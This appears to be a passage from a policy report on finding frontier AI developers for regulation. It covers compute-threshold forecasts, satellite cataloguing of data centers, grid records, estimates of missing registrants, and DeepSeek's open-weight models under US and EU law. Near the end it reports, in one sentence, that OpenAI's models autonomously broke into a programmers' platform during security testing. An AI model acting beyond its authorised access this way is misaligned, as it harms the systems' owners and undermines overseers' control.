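| Models above 10^25, cumulative | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26, cumulative | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. The number of models above the fixed thresholds keeps rising, while the number near the frontier stays at a median of 14–16 a year from 2025 on. An invented example shows why. Suppose the year's training budget is 10^28 operations and the largest run takes a fifth of it, or 2 × 10^27. About 9 × 10^27 operations go to models that use from 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 each. If those models average 6 × 10^26, there are 15 of them. If the budget were ten times larger and divided the same way, the largest run and the average would both grow tenfold, and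 there would still be 15 models near the frontier.

The count depends heavily on the largest run's share of the budget. If that share is 5% instead of 20%, the same arithmetic gives 60 models, and at 50% it gives six. Past shares have varied widely, so Kumar and Manning sample from a range of 5% to 50%, which accounts for much of the spread in their results.

A regulator might prefer a threshold tied to the largest training run because the regulator's workload would stay steady, but someone would have to know the size of that run. That figure currently comes from outside estimates, and the developer with the largest run may have the least reason to publish it.

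Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their predicted ranges. This is weak evidence of the method's accuracy, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. They estimated that there were 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. For that year, however, Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest model to its known value.

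Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecasts a similar number of models above 10^26, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80. The agreement adds little confidence, because both forecasts extrapolate from the same database and so share any gaps in it.

Kumar and Manning say their medians are probably too low because the database includes only models that are widely used, highly cited, expensive or otherwise notable. Nearly every released model near the frontier qualifies, but many models trained with less compute do not. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. The European Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at that level, so finding the providers who must supply a training-data summary would require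 a much wider list. However, the AI Act won't apply to some models in the forecast because they will never be sold in the EU.

These are also counts of models, whereas a register lists companies. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio held, 24 models above 10^26 would mean about nine developers. New York would register fewer, because it excludes developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

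### Cataloging data centers

Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that their dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. They found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, that their power needs doubled every 13 months, and that companies had come to own most of the systems. Those trends probably hold despite the low coverage, but a regulator using the dataset to find particular sites would have missed most of the world's capacity.

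Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers began with similar coverage. According to Epoch AI, the catalog had 13 large American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page shows 86 sites and an estimated 44% by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46% for 3 December 2026, and the hub lists 96 sites. The last ten sites raised the estimated share by only about two percentage points, presumably because the catalog already included the largest sites and more chips were being installed elsewhere.

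These percentages depend on Epoch AI's estimate of total chip sales, which is uncertain, so the 90% range for the latest figure is 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI's staff usually begin looking for a site by reading company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, they searched satellite images of Madison County until they found freshly cleared land and buildings that matched an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Sometimes they find one site while looking for another, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

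Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse in overhead images. Much of the other information comes from permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air quality permit, and the application may list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

The cooling units also indicate a data center's size, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's staff count the fans, measure their diameter, and apply a formula they derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit document implied almost exactly the same amount.

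Power estimates based on cooling equipment are sometimes wrong. The formula for evaporative towers gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the building used a different kind of cooler. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is much more accurate than its estimates of training compute.

The catalog is weakest on small sites, many of them under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside, and in some countries permits are not online. Other groups also face incomplete data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public listings of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy, and treats satellite images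 as an independent layer of evidence.

Researchers who study how governments might find undeclared sites also start from physical signs such as heat and power lines, then compare candidates with other records. But nearly every site in Epoch AI's catalog is one that somebody announced, reported or applied to build, so the catalog's coverage is weak evidence of how well the same methods would find sites that owners were trying to hide.

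### What 10^20 operations per second means in megawatts

The federal order's reporting threshold for computing clusters is 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s using 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. An H100 server holds eight chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 50,000 chips need 6,250 servers and about 64 megawatts. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 73 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead add 20–40%, so the whole facility needs about 87 to 102 megawatts at its peak.

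The answer is different for other chips. Epoch AI, including its pages on individual data centers, gives the power and estimated computing speed of several sites. Dividing the power by the speed shows how much IT power, meaning power for the computers alone, each site would need to reach the trigger.

| Site | Chips | IT power needed for 10^20 operations per second, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 41 MW |
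| Colossus 2, Tennessee | mainly Nvidia | 43 MW |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 60 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 64 MW |
| Calculated from H100 servers | Nvidia H100 | 73 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 106 MW |

A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore be just under the trigger or more than double it, depending on its chips. Epoch AI often infers a site's chip type from the owner's known purchases, so these ratios partly reflect its assumptions.

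According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the data center in Inner Mongolia had about 41,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, or 8 × 10^19 operations per second. By 18 August another building was running, which brought the site to 1.6 × 10^20. Epoch AI inferred that the building was running from its finished structure and from traces of motion on the cooling fans in a satellite image. Outsiders could therefore date when the site passed the level that an American owner would once have had to report, but only to within about ten weeks.

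Horinger may not have passed the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. No single building there reaches it, and the federal definition required fast links between the machines. Epoch AI groups buildings that are close together and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them, and photographs of the roofs don't show whether one does.

Satellite images also don't show what a data center is computing. At a third of its maximum speed, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 22 days. Epoch AI's page lists only seven high-resolution images of the site, so a frontier training run could begin and end between two of them. The site might also look the same if it spent those 22 days answering customers' questions.

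Large data centers are also poor evidence of frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Others used the rest for recommendations, advertising, research or cloud services.

Even the name of the developer using a data center is often a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", and the Horinger entry names Huawei as the chips' owner but no user. For sites that belong to cloud companies, the contracts that would identify the user are often secret. In September 2026 Epoch AI began estimating how much compute individual developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The estimates cover five developers, all of which a regulator already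 knows.

### Energy and grid records

Records that governments collect to manage electricity could fill some of the gaps. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys power plants and utilities, and grid operators keep queues of customers requesting a connection.

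| Record | Size trigger | Who appears in it | Does it name the tenants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center database | 500 kW of IT power | the data center's owner and operator | no |
| EIA survey of power plants | 1 MW of generating capacity | the plant's owner and operator | no |
| EIA survey of utilities | none for customers | the utility, with its total sales by type of customer | no |
| Texas requests for large connections | 75 MW of demand | whoever applies for the connection | only if a tenant applies |

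The EU database has the best coverage on paper, because its reporting threshold is about 150 times lower than the power of a 10^20 cluster. It would include thousands of ordinary data centers that run websites and company email, but officials could sort the entries by IT power and check only the largest. The rules keep figures for individual data centers confidential, so the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. The Commission runs both this database and the AI Office, so it may be able to compare their records internally, if the confidentiality rules allow energy records to be used for another purpose.

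The American surveys are less useful. A data center with its own gas turbines can appear in the EIA's survey as a power plant, while one that buys all its electricity from the grid is counted only as part of a utility's commercial sales. In early 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, who also run buildings full of specialized chips, to report their electricity use. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued, and within weeks the agency had dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the responses.

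Connection queues show planned data centers early, because developers must request power well before they can switch anything on. But the queues can overstate how much will be built. A company that wants one site may apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first, and a speculator may apply without a customer. By the end of 2025, large customers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for more than 200 gigawatts, while the highest demand the grid had ever met was about 85.5 gigawatts. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires applicants for 75 megawatts or more to pay for a study, show that they control the land, and disclose any similar request whose approval would lead them to withdraw this one.

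A search of the queue for AI data centers would therefore return many sites where nothing will ever be built. The applicant may also be a builder that no AI regulator has heard of. At Abilene, Crusoe published the figures for the site's power and chips, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. A record naming Crusoe is still a good lead, but identifying the developer also requires finding out who owns the chips and who uses them.

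### Estimating what both lists missed

Comparing a register with an outside count can identify missing companies and help estimate how many are missing in total. If the two lists are independent, the outside list works like a random sample of the companies that should have registered. In the earlier fish-counting example, the register included six of the ten names on the outside list, so its eight names were probably about 60% of the true total, or about 13.

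A problem arises when both lists favor the same companies. Suppose there are 20 developers, ten famous and ten obscure. The register and the outside count each have 11 names, nine famous and two obscure. At least eight of the famous names must be on both lists, but the obscure names probably don't match at all.

The estimate is then 11 × 11 ÷ 8, or about 15. The two lists together hold 14 names, so an official would conclude that one developer was missing from both, when six actually are. The register would appear to be 73% complete (8 ÷ 11), but the true figure is 55%.

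Estimating the two groups separately would fix this in principle, but the numbers are too small. With no obscure names in common, the formula divides by zero. Statisticians often avoid this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end, which gives 3 × 3 ÷ 1 − 1, or eight obscure developers, close to the true ten. But if one obscure name matched, the same formula would give 3.5.

The estimate can also be too high if the two lists cover different kinds of developers. Cloud companies' customer records would name developers that rent their chips, while a catalog of data centers would mostly point to developers that own them. Suppose ten developers rent and ten own. The customer records name nine renters and two owners, and the catalog points to nine owners and two renters. About four developers would be on both lists, so the estimate would be 11 × 11 ÷ 4, or about 30, instead of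 20. An official who didn't know how each list was made could not tell which of these mistakes had occurred.

Wrong entries also distort the estimate. In the example with ten outside names, four are not on the register. If two of those four had trained their models with less compute than the threshold, the outside list should have had eight names, and the estimate would drop from 13 to 11. Many of Epoch AI's estimates are speculative, so this would happen often near the threshold. Failing to match names that refer to the same company causes a similar error, as it did with the chemical plants. Epoch AI now lists xAI's data center under SpaceXAI, so someone matching names in a spreadsheet could mistake even a very well-known developer for two companies.

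The worst case is a regulator that builds its register from the outside list. If officials wrote to the 12 developers in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count and all 12 registered, the formula would give 12 × 12 ÷ 12 = 12, implying that no developers were missing. To measure the gap, officials would have to set the outside list aside until the register had filled up by other means, and only then write to the companies on it that had not filed.

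## Chinese developers and open-weight models

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, would appear on almost any list of developers compiled by outside observers. It became famous around the world in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivaled American ones at an apparently much lower cost. Yet DeepSeek signed none of the four sets of voluntary commitments, and few of the rules in force require it to file anything.

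DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, so other companies can run and change them without its involvement.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3 and R1

R1 is built on an earlier model called V3. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek (2024) reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips but essentially the same speed for AI arithmetic. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went into pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens and most of the rest into teaching the model to handle longer texts. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million.

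V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and only those count toward the computation. Epoch AI's formula therefore gives 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Running at their maximum 16-bit speed for all the pre-training hours, the chips could have done 9.6 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies that they averaged about a third of that speed. This is plausible for a large run, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the maximum speed is twice as high.

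DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, using 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, which would add at most about 5 × 10^23 operations at 16 bits. R1's total, including V3's training, would be under 4 × 10^24.

### What the figures leave out

People argued most about the $5.576 million figure, because many took it for the full cost of building V3. DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster, because it is a rental price for one successful run.

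Others doubted the training figures themselves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions these doubts and quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, never money. A company that had obtained banned chips would have a motive to leave them out of its account, but this motive is only weak evidence that DeepSeek did so.

The same paper compares V3 with Llama 3.1-405B. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama, about 11.5 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for V3's pre-training. Llama also took about 11.5 times as many operations, by the same formula. Both companies therefore got about the same number of operations from each chip-hour, so DeepSeek's figures don't imply that its chips were unusually efficient. Most of the saving in compute came from using only a small part of V3 for each token.

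Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's V3 can count its parameters, but nobody outside the company can check how many tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it reported, to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The omissions also matter less for V3's legal status than for estimating its cost. The European Commission counts compute used to generate training data but not compute used for failed experiments. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early model in the R1 series. It is unclear whether the reported hours include producing those outputs, but the compute involved would have to be enormous to change V3's legal status.

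Outside observers would probably not have detected this run. In standard servers, 2,048 H100s draw about 2.6 megawatts, well under the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The cluster's computing speed was about 4% of the federal reporting threshold.

### The models of 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) gives the number of active parameters and training tokens for each, which is enough to estimate pre-training compute.

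| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, not counting later training. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to imitate them all. V4-Pro passed the threshold if this work added more than about 3 × 10^23 operations. It would have stayed just under if the work added 1%, Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure for fine-tuning. I expect a model built this way to have used more than 1%, but DeepSeek has not published the number.

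It is also unclear whether the compute used to train the specialists counts toward V4's total. The EU's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs a developer uses for training, and DeepSeek could argue that the specialists played the same role. The Commission could reply that training them was a stage in training V4 and that all of that compute contributed to V4's abilities. The Epoch AI formula is also approximate, so a 3% margin means little.

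DeepSeek's (2026) separate technical documentation for V4 lists the model's size, license and intended uses but not its training compute. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, noted that Epoch AI's estimate was still pending.

There is less public information on the other leading Chinese developers. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives total sizes for two models that preceded V4: 1.1 trillion parameters for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 754 billion for Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Total size is a poor guide to training compute, which depends on the parameters active for each token. V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token and V4-Pro about 3%. If the Moonshot and Zhipu models fell in that range and were trained on 33 trillion tokens, Kimi K2.6 would have taken between 7 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and GLM-5.1 between 5 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24. These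 are guesses, but they suggest that both models were close to the EU threshold and far below the American one.

There appears to be no published operation count for the 2026 models of Alibaba, Xiaomi, Moonshot or Zhipu.

### DeepSeek under each set of rules

| Rule | Would it cover DeepSeek? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule (2024 proposal, lapsed) | no | DeepSeek is not a US person |
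| Checks on cloud customers (2024 proposal, never final) | no, on published figures | V4-Pro took about a tenth of 10^26 operations |
| California's SB 53 | no, on published figures | the same |
| New York's register | no, on published figures | the same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | no, on published figures | the same |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | yes | V4 is far above 10^23 and available in the EU |
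| EU notification of systemic risk | uncertain | V4-Pro's later training is undisclosed |

The federal rule would not have covered DeepSeek, whatever it trained, because the rule applied only to US persons. The cloud proposal could have applied if DeepSeek had rented American computers, but only for a training run above 10^26 operations on a cluster about 25 times as fast as the one that trained V3. Under the export rule of November 2026, a data center in Malaysia would need a license to rent DeepSeek as many chips as were used to train V3. The United States could therefore block such a rental, but the rule applies regardless of what the tenant is training.

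Under the state laws, the operation count alone excludes V4-Pro, so DeepSeek's revenue and location don't matter. V4-Pro would be a frontier model only if its later training had used nine times as many operations as its pre-training. DeepSeek's pre-training compute roughly tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. At that rate it would reach 10^26 operations in early 2029, but this estimate rests on only two models and could easily be wrong. Including reinforcement learning would bring the date forward.

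If DeepSeek did pass 10^26 operations, the revenue test would be hard to apply. The company is private, and California and New York also count the revenue of affiliates under the same control. DeepSeek's founder also founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, so a regulator would need the fund's accounts too. A connection to New York would be easier to establish, since DeepSeek sells access to its models online and a single customer in the state should be enough, but a fine would be hard to collect.

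None of this makes the American lists incomplete. DeepSeek falls outside the rules as legislators wrote them, so better detection would not add it.

In the EU, the compliance deadline also depends on when a model was released. V3 and R1 were on the market before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply for them. According to The Decoder, every DeepSeek release between R1 and V4 still used V3's design, so the Commission may treat those releases as versions of the same model. V4 had a new architecture and new pre-training, and DeepSeek's duties for it began at release. DeepSeek seems to be aware of this, since its documentation calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model" and uses headings that closely resemble those of the documentation form in the EU's code of practice.

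The Commission could also designate V4-Pro as posing systemic risk without settling how many operations its training used, but no such designation is public. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported in 2025 that policymakers were considering changing the compute threshold in response to DeepSeek's rise.

### What Chinese companies have done under the EU rules

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi are all missing from the list of companies that signed the EU's code of practice.

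More of them have published training-data summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, tracks these summaries. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. By 2 December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The researchers gave DeepSeek's summary for V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

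The tracker shows how hard it is to compile a list of missing documents. It names 46 models whose summaries seem to be missing, including models from Google and IBM but none from Chinese developers. The August post had pointed out that Alibaba, Xiaomi, Baidu and Huawei had all recently released models, and by December the tracker had no summaries from any of them. Someone using the list to look for companies in breach would therefore miss Alibaba.

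The new summaries may be partly a response to the information requests that the Commission sent in late August. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies that the Commission has not named. DeepSeek fits the profile of the companies that got the copyright questions, since the researchers had found no summary from it earlier that month. An Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7 named DeepSeek among the companies that the AI Office's 38 new staff would monitor.

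It is harder to check whether Chinese providers have appointed the EU representatives that Article 54 requires. A representative verifies that the provider has drawn up its documentation and keeps a copy for ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. No Chinese developer appears to have announced a representative, but a company could have appointed one without saying so. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request and doesn't mention publishing it. DeepSeek's license could exempt it from the requirement if V4-Pro is below the systemic-risk threshold.

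DeepSeek eventually named a representative under the EU's data protection law in late May 2025, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. By then, Italy had been blocking its app for months.

DeepSeek's record of cooperating with other regulators is mixed. Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*, citing Reuters, reports that Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's rules on sending data abroad or withdraw its app voluntarily. DeepSeek did neither, so she turned to Apple and Google, which run the app stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the privacy regulator and its app returned within ten weeks, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* says DeepSeek committed to Italy's competition authority in December 2025 that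 it would warn Italian users, in Italian, that the chatbot can be wrong.

The Commission has more leverage over some Chinese companies than others. In July 2026 it fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million under a different law (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). AliExpress belongs to Alibaba, which therefore has a large European business to protect, while DeepSeek has an app and some paying customers.

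A public register in China lists developers less well known than these. Companies there must register any AI tool that could significantly affect the public with the country's internet regulator. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* finds DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba on the register, along with many obscure developers. The register covers tools launched in China and does not record training compute, but a European official could use it to decide which developers to ask.

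### What open weights change

A company that sells access to its model over the internet can cut off its customers. The developer of an open-weight model may have no office or customers in a country where people use the model. DeepSeek, for example, releases its parameters under the MIT license, which lets anyone download, change and sell them. A hospital in Lyon could run DeepSeek's V4 on its own computers without the company knowing.

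The Commission's power to take a model off the market is a serious threat to a company that sells access, but it does little about copies that people already have. If Apple and Google had removed DeepSeek's app in Germany, Germans could still have downloaded the model's parameters, and if every website deleted the files, existing copies would keep working.

Other companies host DeepSeek's models for their customers. In *DeepSeek*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Caroli notes that Microsoft offers the models through its Azure cloud. She expects any European restriction based on data protection to affect Microsoft too, but found it unclear whether the AI Act would affect DeepSeek. Nvidia also offers V4-Pro, and states in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* that it neither owns nor developed the model.

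That disclaimer matters legally because the EU's duties fall on whoever places a model on the market under its own name. A host that credits DeepSeek probably has no obligations to the Commission under the rules for general-purpose models. A host is also not a frontier developer under the California and New York laws, because it has not trained the model. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, American hosts could sell access to it in New York, and the only company required to register would be in China.

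The law can also cover companies that modify a model, but it rarely does. In the EU, a company that modifies R1 becomes its provider once it uses more than a third of the original compute. That threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or roughly a million H100-hours at a third of the chips' 16-bit speed. Microsoft presumably used far less to make MAI-DS-R1, its modified version of R1. The Irish researchers' tracker nevertheless lists a training summary for that model, which Microsoft may not have been required to publish.

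The EU's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so DeepSeek's obligations depend on whether V4-Pro's undisclosed later training puts the model over the systemic-risk threshold. Below the threshold, DeepSeek needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. Above it, DeepSeek must also notify the Commission, appoint a representative and assess the model's risks.

Regulators can contact Western developers of open-weight models, such as American or French start-ups, at their offices. But a start-up that trained a frontier model would not have to register in New York if it earned $500 million or less.

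Open-weight developers are especially likely to stay below that threshold, because much of the money from their models goes to the companies that host them. At DeepSeek's listed price of $3.48 per million output tokens, a developer would have to sell about 144 trillion tokens a year to earn $500 million from output alone. That becomes harder as its models become more popular with other hosts. A revenue test therefore tends to exempt the developers with the least control over how people use their models.

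### How much the gap matters

The case for tolerating this depends on how far Chinese open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own paper put the lag at three to six months.

The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI added tests whose questions are not public, and on its full set V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. I find CAISI's estimate more convincing. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in American companies leading, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's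 published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate compares only released models, so V4 was probably further behind the models that American laboratories were using internally.

An average of eight months hides large differences between subjects.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
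| Software engineering, unpublished tasks (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

One could argue from the last row that the omission is tolerable. Frontier laws exist largely because nobody knows what the newest models can do. If American companies reach each new level of ability first, their tests and incident reports reveal the dangers before a downloadable model has the same skills, which gives governments and software companies some months to prepare. By this reasoning, a regulator with limited staff should focus on the few leading companies. Heim and Koessler's view of the threshold as a first filter rests on the same reasoning.

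The opposing argument is that a lag only postpones the problem. The Star recalled that in July 2026, during security testing, OpenAI's models on their own broke into a platform for programmers. If the eight-month lag holds for hacking, anyone could download a similarly skilled model by about the spring of 2027. OpenAI could stop its agents and investigate what they had done, but whoever runs a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, and others might never learn of an incident.

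Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 after roughly 10^25 operations of pre-training, a tenth of the American threshold. The state laws could therefore cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability but exempt another that releases an open-weight model with the same ability eight months later.

Which side is right depends on the danger. The lag helps a great deal if the danger is a developer losing control of a model with unfamiliar abilities, because the leading companies will meet the problem first. It helps much less against misuse by criminals, because a few months' warning is useful only if people spend the time fixing their systems.

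The lag may also have shrunk since April. The Irish researchers cite a Reuters report that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released later in 2026, was comparable with the larger American models. They could not find a training summary for it in August, and it was still missing from their tracker in December.
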